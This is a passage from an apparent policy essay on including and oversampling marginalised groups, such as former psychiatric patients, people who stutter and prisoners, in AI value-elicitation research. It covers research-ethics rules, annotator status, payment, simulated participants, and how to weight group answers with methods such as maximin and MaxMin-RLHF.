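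Letting people define themselves has drawbacks too. Diana Rose, who was given insulin coma therapy in 1971 and spent years in and out of hospital, became the world's first professor of user-led research in 2013. She used to think that anyone who identified as mad was mad, but in Aftab's *Mixed Bag #21* she writes that a course of antidepressants no longer seems enough to her to qualify. She also sees problems with counting only "serious mental illness". Bhargavi Davar, an Indian activist whose work Gold and Rembis discuss, didn't call herself mad because she thought the word depended too much on Western arguments with psychiatry.

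People who use the same psychiatric services can also want opposite things from them. In North America, those who want to improve psychiatry from within often call themselves consumers, while those who see it as something they lived through often call themselves survivors. Some survivors want to abolish psychiatry.

Procknow (2025), in *Monopolized Madness*, accuses Mad studies of shutting consumers out. He identifies as a consumer and schizoaffective, and believes his condition has both biological and social causes. He searched peer-reviewed work in English from 2013 to 2023 and noted how authors described themselves. His sample included 41 journal articles and 47 chapters from three anthologies. Only two authors described themselves solely as consumers. One was Procknow, and the other used the label "non-survivor/consumer", which might mean someone who is neither.

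Procknow acknowledges that some authors may have kept their identity private. His count also can't show why consumers are missing, because it doesn't include people who were turned away or never applied. He believes the exclusion is deliberate, and he has some evidence, since an editor of one of the anthologies wrote that its contributors completely rejected medical explanations of their experiences.

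Harris (2025), in *From Tension to Cross-Constituency Solidarity*, agrees that consumers are missing but suggests other possible reasons. Survivors and consumers have argued for decades, and many consumers may see a field full of survivors and assume it isn't for them. Harris wants the two groups to work together where they can and stop trying to convert each other.

A developer that recruits former patients through a Mad studies network will probably hear mostly from survivors, while one that asks a hospital for volunteers will probably hear mostly from satisfied consumers. Either could truthfully say it had consulted 200 former patients, but that description wouldn't show which group it had mostly heard from. A developer would do better to recruit through both routes and report the two sets of answers separately.

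Variety within a group is itself a reason to oversample, as the low agreement within groups in earlier projects suggested. It would be a mistake to average the members' answers and present the result as what psychiatric patients want.

### What the critics want instead

The disability movement's motto is "Nothing About Us Without Us". Whittaker and colleagues take this to mean that disabled people should own the decisions that affect them, not just be consulted. Before the Toronto event, Costa and colleagues handed out cards saying that people could always refuse to tell their story, and should ask who would profit from it and whether they would be paid. Pay mattered especially to disabled people because, when Whittaker and colleagues wrote, American law still allowed some employers to pay disabled workers less than the minimum wage, and one non-profit had paid some of them in gift cards.

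Here is how a project on self-harm might change if former patients had this kind of control:

| | The developer keeps control | Former patients share control |
|---|---|---|
| Question | When should the chatbot alert someone? | Should it ever alert anyone, and whom? |
| Data | The developer stores the interviews and can reuse them | Participants decide who can see them and for how long |
| Results | The developer adopts the suggestions it likes | Participants can block a rule or publish their objections |
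| Payment | A fee for answering questions | A wage for planning and analysis as well |
| Refusal | A person can leave | Participants can also stop the project |

Patients may share control of a project in name only. In mental health research, coproduction refers to projects in which researchers and patients are supposed to share power. Wilde argues that these projects often fail because patients can't change what counts as accepted knowledge when they disagree with clinicians. Rose, in *On personal epiphanies and collective knowledge in survivor research and action*, regards patient involvement as an important advance, but thinks the mainstream emphasis on method limits what patients can achieve. An AI developer might, for example, let former patients choose every question and then discard their answers because the sample was too small.

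Some critics don't want to share control at all. Russo wants people who have been through psychiatry to develop their knowledge independently of it. The first NSUN writer wants them to build their own spaces instead of accepting more invitations.

### Would control make oversampling acceptable?

Letting participants choose the question would address most of the objection to "edge cases". The man who stutters could ask why the assistant has a time limit, and the people with schizophrenia could ask why the chatbot treats them with suspicion because of their diagnosis. Giving them this control would also address much of the complaint about extraction, provided the developer can't overrule them. A developer that won't give them a veto could at least promise in advance to publish each rule they propose and its reasons for rejecting any.

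Control over data is harder to provide. A participant who regrets an interview can have the recording deleted. But if the developer has already trained a model on her labels, deleting them won't remove their effect, and retraining the model could be very expensive. The developer should therefore give her a deadline for withdrawing everything, and tell her plainly that it can't undo the training after that.

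A developer can fix only part of what Russo objects to. It can stop its chatbot from treating a diagnosis as a reason to disbelieve someone and decide when the chatbot contacts the police, but it can't change the law that lets a doctor detain someone after the police arrive. Former patients with real control might therefore decide to have the chatbot alert the authorities less often, even if they think some callers need help.

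Sharing control could make unequal access worse. Someone with two jobs may manage a one-hour survey but not a meeting every two weeks for six months. Good pay, short terms and evening meetings would help, but people in a crisis would still be largely absent. A developer could use a small, well-paid group to run the project and a larger, anonymous sample to check whether that group had missed anything.

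The right to refuse gives tired communities some protection, but it matters who exercises it. If the committee of a patients' organisation turns a project down, members who wanted to take part lose their chance. If each member decides alone, the organisation can't stop ten developers from approaching the same 500 people. As a compromise, the organisation could decide which developers may approach its members, and each member could decide whether to answer.

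Disagreement within a group is the hardest problem for shared control. Suppose 120 of the 200 former patients want the chatbot never to alert anyone, and the other 80 believe that an alert once saved their lives or could have. Giving former patients control then means giving it to the 120, and the 80 may be no happier with that than with leaving the decision to the company. The developer and the former patients would have to agree beforehand on how the group will vote and how the losing side will be protected.

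A developer could respond to critics who want independence by paying a survivors' organisation to test its chatbot, and letting the organisation choose the methods and publish whatever it finds. It might question 200 people, or ask six members who know the subject well. The developer would have less control over the results and no guarantee of a usable sample, but it might hear from people who would never have answered its own advertisement.

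## What do research-ethics rules allow and require?

A developer may still need an ethics committee's approval even if former patients want to take part in a project and help run it. In the United States, this committee is called an institutional review board (IRB). It reviews the plan before recruitment starts and can approve it, require changes or reject it. The rules grew out of medical scandals, and for a long time they mainly protected vulnerable people from researchers. Newer versions also take into account the harm of leaving them out of research.

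### From protection to inclusion

In 1979 an American national commission published the Belmont Report, which the US health department (HHS) keeps online as *Read the Belmont Report*. One of its three principles is justice, which concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission wrote that in the 19th century doctors experimented mostly on poor patients in public wards, while private patients got most of the improved care. In the Tuskegee study, researchers withheld effective treatment from poor Black men with syphilis to keep observing the disease.

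The commission therefore wanted boards to check that researchers had chosen a group because of the research question, not because the group was easy to find or manipulate. If a study is risky and offers no treatment, researchers should recruit less burdened people first, unless the study directly concerns the more burdened group's condition. By this test, a developer could recruit former psychiatric patients to help decide how a chatbot should respond to self-harm, but would struggle to justify recruiting them to rate recipes just because they were easy to reach through a day centre.

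According to The Publication Plan's *Redefining research ethics for a fairer future* (2025), however, rules meant to protect pregnant people led researchers to exclude them from drug trials. Doctors then had less evidence about which drugs were safe in pregnancy. As the encyclopedia article *Research Policy* describes, groups once excluded as vulnerable began to demand access to research. Some boards now check whether researchers have protected vulnerable people too much as well as too little. *IRB Policy 14.1 Equitable Subject Selection* (2025), from UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas, includes the question of whether researchers have "overprotected" vulnerable people and so denied them the chance to take part.

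The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research, changed in the same direction. *DoH2013 vs DoH2024* (Reiter, 2024) compares the old and new wording side by side.

| Text | When researchers may recruit a vulnerable group |
|---|---|
| Belmont Report, 1979 (risky research without treatment) | After less burdened groups, unless the research directly concerns the group's own condition |
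| Helsinki, 2013 | If the research answers the group's health needs or priorities, the group stands to benefit, and a non-vulnerable group couldn't take its place |
| Helsinki, 2024 | If the research answers the group's health needs and priorities, the group stands to benefit, and either a less vulnerable group couldn't take its place or exclusion would prolong or worsen disparities |

The 2024 Declaration also requires researchers to weigh the harms of exclusion against the harms of inclusion. Its Article 19 describes people in situations of greater vulnerability as at risk of "being wronged or incurring harm". PREPARED, a European research-ethics project, had asked the drafters to keep the words about being wronged, because deceit can wrong people without harming them. A developer that had already settled its chatbot's rules would wrong participants in this way if it told them their answers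 would shape the chatbot.

The Declaration covers medical research, so it doesn't directly govern most surveys about chatbots, but its reasoning applies to them too. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 AI projects that involved outsiders in design or development. Most recruited either the people who would operate the system or those who supplied its data. Some left out groups that were hard to engage or only indirectly involved, such as the patients in a project on a tool for healthcare workers.

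### Labels or layers?

Older research-ethics rules identified vulnerable people by listing groups. Florencia Luna, an Argentine philosopher, argued in 2009 that vulnerability comes in layers that circumstances can add or remove. In her example, being a woman doesn't make someone vulnerable, but living in a country that denies women reproductive rights adds a layer, and being poor adds another. She later proposed that researchers deal first with layers that cause others. For example, a refugee without a work permit can't safely complain about her employer, so he can underpay her, and then she can't afford to leave.

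The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) took a similar view when it revised its international guidelines in 2016. CIOMS's *Revision process* explains why the council stopped treating whole groups as vulnerable and began considering the characteristics that put particular people at risk. Guideline 15 requires researchers and ethics committees to provide specific protections for such people. For example, a researcher can explain the study aloud to someone who can't read. *Revised CIOMS International Ethical Guidelines* (2016) adds that researchers need a good scientific reason to exclude a group.

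Some critics would abandon the concept of vulnerability. Zagorac, in *How Should We Treat the Vulnerable?*, quotes the complaint that it has become "too nebulous to be meaningful". Assessing layers of vulnerability also takes more work than checking a list of vulnerable groups, because a board has to find out how each participant lives, and a busy board may not do it. A list at least reminds every board to consider prisoners.

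Luna's approach is more useful for designing a project, though. A developer using a list of vulnerable groups that includes disabled people would flag a lawyer who uses a wheelchair but miss a woman hiding from her brothers. If the developer instead asked what could go wrong for each person, it would notice that a text message confirming the woman's interview could endanger her, and that it shouldn't send one.

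### What an American board checks

The main American regulation is the Common Rule. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives the criteria for approving a study. Researchers must minimise the risks, which must be reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge. The selection of participants must be equitable, and review boards should take special care with people vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and people with little money or education.

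An earlier version of the list also included pregnant women and "mentally disabled persons". A diagnosis alone no longer puts a former psychiatric patient on the list if they make decisions as well as anyone else.

Ethics boards don't count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. For example, a board can object if interviews would distress 200 former patients, but whether the resulting chatbot will send the police to too many people is largely not for it to consider.

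Most surveys and interviews with adults are exempt from the full requirements if they meet at least one of three conditions:

- The researchers record the answers in a way that doesn't readily identify anyone.
- Disclosure wouldn't reasonably expose people to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
- The answers do identify people, but a board has carried out a limited review of how the researchers protect their privacy.

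A question about wheelchair ramps may meet the second condition. A record that someone has had psychosis probably won't, so the developer should either keep the answers anonymous or ask for the limited review.

The exemption for surveys and interviews doesn't cover children. Research with them usually needs a parent's permission, and the child's own agreement if they are old enough to give it. The exemption also doesn't cover prisoners, unless the study is aimed at a broader population and includes them only incidentally. A study that deliberately includes 200 prisoners therefore could not be exempt, though one whose random sample happens to contain two still could be.

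### When is an annotator a research subject?

The Common Rule applies only to institutions that take federal money or have agreed to follow it, as Kaushik, Lipton and London explain in *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*. A company that pays for its own research generally doesn't have to follow the rule, though partnering with a university may bring the project under it. Maryland has also extended the federal requirements to all human-subjects research in the state.

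Even where the rule applies, an annotator may not count as a human subject, because the definition covers only a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains information. A crowdworker who marks which photographs contain a bicycle gives the researcher information about the photographs. The information would be about the workers if the researcher were studying whether tired workers miss more bicycles.

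Universities disagree about what counts as human-subjects research. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College under which interviews about products or policies may not count. Loyola University counts any project that surveys or interviews people and publishes the data.

Kaushik and colleagues prefer the narrower reading. They argue that when computer scientists labelled small datasets themselves, nobody thought they were experimenting on themselves, so someone hired to do the same task is doing a researcher's job and should have the same status. By this reasoning, the two researchers who stutter and relabelled the podcast clips were working as researchers, and anyone they hired to help would have been too.

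The argument works less well for value elicitation. A researcher who has never been on a psychiatric ward can mark bicycles in place of a former patient but can't supply the former patient's preferences. Whether a preference label counts as information about the person who gave it therefore depends on what the developer wants from it. InstructGPT's contractors applied the company's standards, so their labels were mostly information about answers. PRISM's participants expressed their own values, and the researchers compared groups, so those labels were information about people.

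Deliberate oversampling usually counts as research on human subjects, as PRISM does. A developer that recruits 200 former patients, records that they are former patients and compares their choices with other people's is studying them and collecting data about them, even if it calls them annotators.

Researchers can still avoid review by dividing the work. One team collects labels, removes the names and publishes the data without analysing the workers. A second team then uses the anonymous worker numbers to study how the workers differ. The second team has no contact with the workers and handles no identifiable information, so perhaps neither team needs approval, although a single team doing both jobs would. Kaushik and colleagues want the Common Rule to cover researchers who release such data as well as those who analyse them. They also want boards to review linked studies together, because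 a team could otherwise split one study into two.

Practice varies a great deal. Of 703 crowdsourcing papers published at leading language-processing venues from 2015 to 2020, only 14 mentioned ethical review or an exemption. More recent papers report several arrangements:

- For *InterMT* (2025), a preference dataset with 30 full-time annotators, the researchers got approval from a board at Peking University.
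- For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the contractors who supplied the annotators, Scale AI and Translated, carried out the ethical review.
- The researchers behind *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) treated their annotators as hired workers who fell below their institution's threshold for review.
- For *MemArena* (2026), three unpaid annotators checked a model's answers about simulated data, and the researchers didn't seek review.

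The last two are easy to defend, since the annotators were judging made-up material. Letting contractors review their own project is harder to defend, because they lose business if they say no. HelpSteer3 removed profanity, harmful content and stereotypes before annotators saw anything. That protects annotators, but a project on self-harm couldn't do the same without removing the material it needs to ask about.

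These rules don't entitle annotators who aren't research subjects to a consent form or review by an independent board. Kaushik and colleagues would rely on labour and workplace-safety law for them, but many crowdworkers are independent contractors, whom such laws often don't cover. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) recommends following a board's usual practices, including asking for consent and warning people about offensive content, even when no board has jurisdiction. Nobody enforces this advice, so a developer should at least publish what it did.

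### Too much money or too little?

Ethics boards have traditionally worried that researchers will pay participants too much. The Belmont commission defined undue influence as securing someone's agreement with an excessive or improper reward, and added that an ordinary reward could also be undue influence if the person was especially vulnerable. A man about to lose his flat might agree to read conversations about suicide for $150 even though he knows they will make him ill. He might also hide his history of depression to qualify.

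Annotators are more often paid too little, as the surveys of Kenyan and Egyptian data workers suggested. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reproduces a checklist from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, under which data workers should get at least the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector". If that means the researchers' country, an American team would owe a full-time worker in Nairobi about $1,260 a month at the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, or four to six times the most common pay in the Kenyan survey. If it means the worker's country, the Kenyan minimum is enough. The difference is large, so the conference should specify which country it means.

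Cutting the fee is a poor way to prevent undue influence. Someone who needs rent money may still accept $20, and then he takes the same risk for less pay. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argued in 2005 that if a review board has already rejected studies with unreasonable risks, a generous payment can't lead people into one. This is mostly right, but a board judges the risk to a typical participant, and a particular participant may know something about himself that makes the study riskier for him.

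A developer can reduce the pressure without paying less. It can pay the full fee to anyone who stops early, so that nobody has to finish a distressing task to earn it. It can also offer equally well-paid work on harmless material, so that someone with a history of depression has no financial reason to hide that history. The developer should warn people on disability or unemployment benefits that a large one-off payment might reduce their benefits.

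### People who can't consent

Some people can't decide for themselves whether to join a study, for example because of advanced dementia. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, researchers must assume that an adult can decide, and must offer practical help before concluding otherwise. Capacity also depends on the decision, so a woman who can't manage her savings may still understand what it means to answer ten questions about a chatbot.

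If someone lacks capacity, the Act forbids research that would legally need their consent unless an approved ethics committee accepts the project. The main conditions are:

1. The research is connected with the condition that impairs the person's mind or brain, or with its treatment.
2. Researchers have reason to believe that they couldn't do the research as effectively using only people who can consent.
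3. The research could benefit the person without a disproportionate burden, or else aims at knowledge about the causes, treatment or care of the same or a similar condition. In the second case, the risk must be negligible and the research must not significantly intrude on the person's freedom or privacy.
4. The researchers consult a carer, or someone else who knows the person and isn't paid to look after them, about whether the person would want to take part.
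5. The researchers stop if the person seems to object.

Research-ethics rules would almost certainly not allow a general study of AI values to include a man with advanced dementia. Whether chatbots should be blunt, for example, has nothing to do with dementia, and researchers can ask other people. The rules might allow a narrower study. Suppose he keeps asking a voice assistant where his late wife is, and researchers want to know which replies calm him. This question concerns the care of people with his condition, and people without dementia can't show how he will react. His daughter could advise on whether he would have wanted to help. If he pushed the device away, the session would have to end.

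These conditions protect him, but they keep people like him out of surveys meant to describe what all adults want. The Act has no equivalent of Helsinki's instruction to weigh the harms of exclusion. A developer can't solve this by oversampling, so it should report that its results leave out people who couldn't consent.

### Disability rights and the EU AI Act

Article 4(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires governments to closely consult and actively involve disabled people, including children, when making decisions about issues that concern them. Governments must do this through the organisations that represent disabled people. In 2018 the UN committee that oversees the convention said that disabled people must lead and govern these organisations, so a charity run by nondisabled professionals wouldn't qualify.

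The duty falls on states, so a private developer has no direct obligation under Article 4(3). The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it. But if a European government wants a chatbot to advise people on disability benefits, it should consult disabled people's organisations. A survey of 200 randomly chosen wheelchair users would be useful but wouldn't replace that consultation. The article also gives disabled people less control than many disability scholars want, because a government can consult an organisation and still reject its advice.

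The EU's AI Act covers a different situation, in which a company tests a high-risk system on people in the real world. Article 60 requires appropriate protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Article 61 requires participants' informed consent, and they must first be told the test's purpose and length, their right to leave, and how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded. They can withdraw at any time and have their personal data deleted. Testing for law enforcement has a limited exception to the consent requirement.

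Both articles apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. That proposal concerned a different chapter of the Act.

Few value-elicitation projects will fall under Articles 60 and 61, because comparing two written answers isn't a real-world test and a general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk. But the Act's high-risk list includes systems that set priorities for sending emergency services. Article 60 doesn't apply to asking former patients when a chatbot should alert someone, but it may well apply if the developer then tests their answers by passing real users' messages to an emergency dispatcher.

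### Four plans

A survey that adds 200 wheelchair users to a general sample should be easy to approve. The participants can consent, the questions are ordinary, and the developer has a reason to recruit them if it wants to know how their views differ. In the United States the survey would probably be exempt. The practical risk is that someone could identify a participant from a rare combination of disability, age and town, so the developer should publish only broad categories. The developer also has to make the survey accessible, or it will mostly hear from wheelchair users who have no other disability.

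Asking people who have had psychosis to rate conversations about delusions is riskier. They generally have the capacity to consent, but an ethics board may decide that the study is more than a harmless survey and needs fuller review. The developer can argue that the research directly concerns their condition, and that without them the chatbot may treat people like them badly. The risk also depends on the number of participants. If 1 in 50 would become seriously distressed, the developer should expect about four cases among 200 people, but has only a one in three chance of any among 20. If the developer only wants to find faults in its rules, 20 people may be enough, and exposing another 180 would be hard to justify.

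Participants should be able to read a description of each conversation and skip any they don't want to have. The developer also needs to agree with them beforehand on what staff will do if someone becomes unwell. Otherwise, staff might send police to check on a former patient who took part to criticise such visits.

Prisoners would be the hardest group to include in HHS-funded research that asks people to rank chatbot answers. *§ 46.306 Permitted research involving prisoners*, in the online federal code, allows four kinds of study: research on the causes and effects of crime and imprisonment, on prisons and prisoners as such, on conditions that particularly affect prisoners, and on practices likely to improve participants' health or well-being. HHS's *Subpart C* adds a narrow exception for some epidemiology. A general ranking of answers fits none of these. A low-risk study of how a chatbot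 should advise people in prison might qualify as research on prisoners as such.

Boards must also consider whether the advantages of taking part would distort a prisoner's judgement, as SLU's *Subpart C* sets out. If a prison job pays 50 cents an hour, a $20 fee equals 40 hours' wages. Paying prisoners much less than other participants would avoid that problem but exploit them. Paying everyone the same and holding prisoners' money until release might help, though a prisoner with children outside may need it sooner.

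Refugees who label data under contract may get no research protection. If they follow the company's guidelines, they are workers, and the important questions are whether they may legally work, what they earn, and whether they can complain without losing their job or shelter. If the developer oversamples refugees to learn how a chatbot should handle asylum questions, it is studying them and should seek ethics review. It also shouldn't keep a file linking their names to countries of origin, since a leak could endanger their relatives. If it hires refugees only because they are cheap and available, it is doing what the Belmont commission warned against, although the commission was writing about research.

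### Could carers or simulations answer instead?

A developer could spare people the burden by asking someone else to answer for them. For people who can't speak or consent, the usual choice is a relative or carer. The Belmont commission wanted these representatives to protect the participant by watching the research and withdrawing him if necessary, which is a different task from answering for him. A son may be good at noticing that his mother is tired, but when he says that a chatbot should report every fall to the family, he may be describing his own wishes.

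Relatives also guess wrong fairly often. In a 2006 review, David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies in which someone close to a patient predicted which treatments the patient would want. The predictions were right 68% of the time. Nobody has shown that relatives do better with questions about chatbots, which most families have never discussed. A developer should try pictures, a speech device or a longer session with the person before asking carers, and should record any answers from carers as the carers' views.

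Language models are another possible substitute for human participants. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals for using them this way, including three commercial products. Ten were in favour, five were mixed and one was critical. The goals included making research faster or larger (14 proposals), making it cheaper (eight), adding demographic diversity (eight) and protecting people from harm (six). One proposal's example of a study too risky for human participants was testing what to say to someone who is suicidal.

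Agnew and colleagues list practical problems with simulated participants, such as invented facts, opinions fixed at the time of training and poor imitation of minority views. They accept that better models may overcome these problems, and models have improved a lot since 2024. For a rare group, though, a developer still has to check the simulation against real people. Estimating former patients' views on one question to within 5 points takes about 384 former patients, which is more people than the simulation was supposed to replace. The developer could check a few questions and trust the model on the rest, but the questions worth asking are often new ones.

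Their deeper objection is that taking part gives people some power. A person can refuse, complain, or tell a journalist that the study is unethical, but with simulated participants, the developer makes all of these decisions. They also argue that researchers understand people partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place. If an alien in a laboratory pressed a button marked "2", nobody would know whether it had expressed a preference, and they see a similar problem with a model's answers.

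The objection about power also applies to many human studies. A crowdworker who chooses between two answers and never learns how the choice was used has little more influence than a simulation. If a company would ignore what former patients said, simulating them at least spares them an interview. But the company should then say that it tested a simulation, not that it consulted former patients.

Simulations are easier to defend for writing test cases, as Transluce did with its simulated users in crisis. Starting with simulations also fits the Belmont commission's advice to check whether a study needs human subjects. A developer can then show a few former patients only the replies that still seem doubtful, so the patients would read far fewer distressing conversations.

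## How much should the answers count?

Suppose that a developer has to choose between two policies for the voice assistant that cuts off people who stutter. Policy X keeps the three-second limit on silence. That suits 98 fluent speakers in a group of 100, but the assistant is useless to the two who stutter. Under policy Y it waits longer, so fluent speakers find it a little slow and the other two can use it with some effort. Everyone scores both policies from 0 to 10:

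| Policy | Each of 98 fluent speakers | Each of 2 people who stutter | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Y | 9 | 5 | 8.92 | 5 |

X has the higher average. Y is better by maximin, the rule of choosing the option under which the worst-off person does best. The developer could also add up the scores after giving each person who stutters a weight of w:

X: 98 × 10 + 2w × 0 = 980

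Y: 98 × 9 + 2w × 5 = 882 + 10w

Y then wins only if w is more than 9.8, so each of the two has to count for more than 9.8 fluent speakers.

Recruiting more people who stutter doesn't settle which rule to use. If the developer recruits 50 of them and 50 fluent speakers, and everyone gives the same scores as before, X still wins by 9.8 to 8.92 once design weights restore the two groups' real shares. Without the weights, Y wins by 7 to 5, because 2% of the population has half of the influence. Y overtakes X once people who stutter make up more than a sixth of the sample, which is equivalent to giving each of them more than 9.8 times the weight of a fluent speaker. If a developer chose the size of the group to suit its budget and left out the design weights, it would be setting a moral weight unintentionally.

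### Equality, stakes, priority and vetoes

The simplest position is that everyone's answer should count the same. The developer then doesn't have to judge who is disadvantaged, and it can't easily rig the result by favouring people who agree with it. But equal votes don't reflect how much people care. A vote on the voice assistant would go 98 to 2 for X even if the fluent speakers barely noticed the difference. The same two people may also lose every time, on captions and time limits as well as pauses, and that unfairness doesn't show up in any single vote.

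In 2010 the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argued that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. Here each fluent speaker stands to lose 1 point and each person who stutters stands to gain 5, so the two who stutter should have five votes each. X still wins, by 98 to 10. Weighting votes this way is the same as comparing total scores, so a developer that adds up honest scores has already allowed for stakes and would count them twice if it also multiplied by them.

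The stakes depend on what the assistant is for. If it only plays music, a gain of 5 may be about right. If people use it to call an ambulance, the two who stutter might gain 50 or more on the same scale, and then Y wins without any special weight.

Others think that a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. John Rawls held an extreme form of this view, that a society should arrange its economic inequalities to benefit its worst-off group as much as possible. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 with a case in which two patients have pneumonia and a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Under maximin, the rule of favoring whoever is worst off, the doctor should treat the patient with cancer.

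Harsanyi's objection works against absolute priority for the worst-off, but a developer can still give them some extra weight. It then has to specify how much. Someone who thinks a point should count three times as much for a person at 0 as for a person at 9 will still choose X.

Finally, a group could have a veto. This is easiest to defend when a decision mainly concerns the group and others lose little if it says no. One example is whether the developer may publish recordings of people stuttering. A veto over how long the assistant waits would help less than it seems, because blocking a change leaves the existing rule in place, and that rule may already fail the group. Its members would also need the power to propose changes.

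### Who draws the groups?

Developers usually apply maximin to groups, since one person's scores are too erratic to base a policy on. The result can then depend on how the developer draws the groups. If the developer divides the 100 people by age into two groups of 50, and one person who stutters falls into each, both groups give X an average of 9.8 and Y an average of 8.92. Maximin compares only these averages, so it now selects X, even though the two people who stutter get nothing from it.

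Developers tend to use the traits they already record, which may not be the ones that matter. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was. Demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratings, partly because most of the variation came from the requests themselves. Allowing for combinations of traits raised this to about 7%. People with more experience of toxic behaviour online gave higher harm ratings, while race, income and sexual orientation were not significant predictors on their own. A maximin rule for racial groups could therefore have missed the difference linked to experience of toxic behaviour online.

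The developer could instead group people by how they answer. But a group defined by a shared opinion may give low scores only because of that opinion. Suppose one man gives 0 to every chatbot that refuses to explain how to make weapons and 1 to one that explains it. If everyone else would give the one that explains it at least 1, maximin selects it for everyone. The developer has to decide beforehand which complaints can count, because a complaint doesn't necessarily show a fault, just as the sadist's complaint didn't show a fault in the rule against threats.

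### Exaggeration

Extra weight also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In the voice assistant case, a single fluent speaker who prefers X can claim that Y is worth nothing to him. This lowers Y's minimum score from 5 to 0, so maximin no longer favours it, but lowers Y's average by only 0.09. Using group averages limits the effect, since one liar among 98 can't change his group's average by much.

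In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that under any voting rule with three or more possible outcomes, someone will sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences, unless a single voter always decides the result. Developers can at least check whether people can use the product at all, instead of asking them how high their own stakes are.

If members of a group count ten times as much as others, people also have more reason to claim membership. As the example about former psychiatric patients showed, if one person in a hundred claims membership falsely, outsiders can fill a third of a rare group's places. Extra weight would then multiply the outsiders' influence as well as the real members'.

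### What citizens' assemblies do

Organisers of citizens' assemblies faced similar choices before AI developers did. An assembly brings together a few dozen people or more, chosen to resemble the population, to hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Involve, a British organisation that promotes public participation, advises that small assemblies may need to over-recruit from some groups so that nobody is the only person from their group.

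Another approach is to let a group meet separately. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* describes a 2020 project in which 50 members of the British public discussed technologies such as facial recognition. According to Participedia, an online record of such projects, the organisers recruited additional people who were LGBTQ, disabled or from ethnic minorities for parallel workshops.

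*Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity* (Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael, 2016) argues for letting people with less power talk among themselves as one stage of a larger discussion. The only member of a minority at a table may feel that everyone is watching and expects them to speak for the whole minority. In a separate meeting, members of the minority can practise their arguments and find out how much they disagree with each other. *Talking with like-minded people* (Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund) also suggests that protected spaces can make politics easier for people who find disagreement hard to face.

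Experiments by Karpowitz and the political scientist Tali Mendelberg show that women's influence in a group depends on both their numbers and the voting rule. Women had the least influence when they were outnumbered and the group decided by majority. In women-only groups, they spoke more and raised more of their own concerns, whatever the voting rule. The experiments suggest that recruiting a large majority of women would reduce men's advantage in a mixed group that decides by majority. A developer that adds two former patients to a panel of twelve and takes majority votes may therefore learn little from them.

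Separate meetings can also change the agenda. Raphael and Karpowitz helped organise a forum on city-run broadband in Silicon Valley for people with poor internet access. The organisers hadn't planned to discuss online security, even though one of them taught the subject. A blind participant described how someone had stolen his identity. Others had similar fears, and security became a major part of the group's recommendations. *Deliberative democracy and inequality* (Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond, 2009) reports that participants in such forums considered a range of views and persuaded outsiders that their discussions were legitimate. These are case studies, so they don't show that a mixed group would have missed the issue.

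Like-minded people may also push each other towards extreme views. Abdullah and colleagues reply that their groups would share a position in society, which is different from sharing an opinion. They cite a Finnish experiment on immigration in which supporters, opponents and mixed groups all shifted towards favouring looser restrictions. The supporters became slightly more extreme, but people in like-minded groups learned as much as people in mixed ones. The results are fairly reassuring about polarisation, but the experiment tested groups with shared opinions, not the marginalised groups that Abdullah and colleagues have in mind.

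An Australian project on reconciliation with Indigenous people combined separate and joint meetings. Indigenous participants first met in several regions, and their discussions informed the proposals that a nationally representative meeting later considered. With a proportional sample alone, most tables at the national meeting would have had no Indigenous member. If a group makes up 3% of 300 participants, for example, its nine members can't cover 25 tables. Putting two at each table would take 50 people, or a sixth of the meeting. The organisers would have to decide whether to correct for this overrepresentation in the final vote.

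The Australian design gave a small group more influence over what everyone discussed without giving its members extra votes. A developer could do the same by asking former psychiatric patients to propose rules for a chatbot, then asking a representative sample to choose among them. This should ensure that good proposals are heard, but the majority could still reject them, including Y if the two people who stutter proposed it.

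### Training a model for the worst-off group

An ordinary reward model fits an average of everyone's preferences. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replaced this average with maximin. Their method works as follows:

1. Start with several reward models and assign each annotator to the one that best predicts their labels.
2. Retrain each reward model on the labels of its own annotators, then reassign the annotators, and repeat until they stop moving between groups.
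3. Train the language model in small steps, each time improving its score with whichever group is currently worst off.

Nobody has to tell the method who belongs to which group, though someone has to choose the number of groups.

Chakraborty and colleagues first showed that a single reward model can predict a minority's preferences poorly. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the first group's choices correctly 70% of the time and the second group's 67% of the time. When the second group had ten times as many users, accuracy fell to 42% for the first group, which is worse than chance, and rose to 72% for the second.

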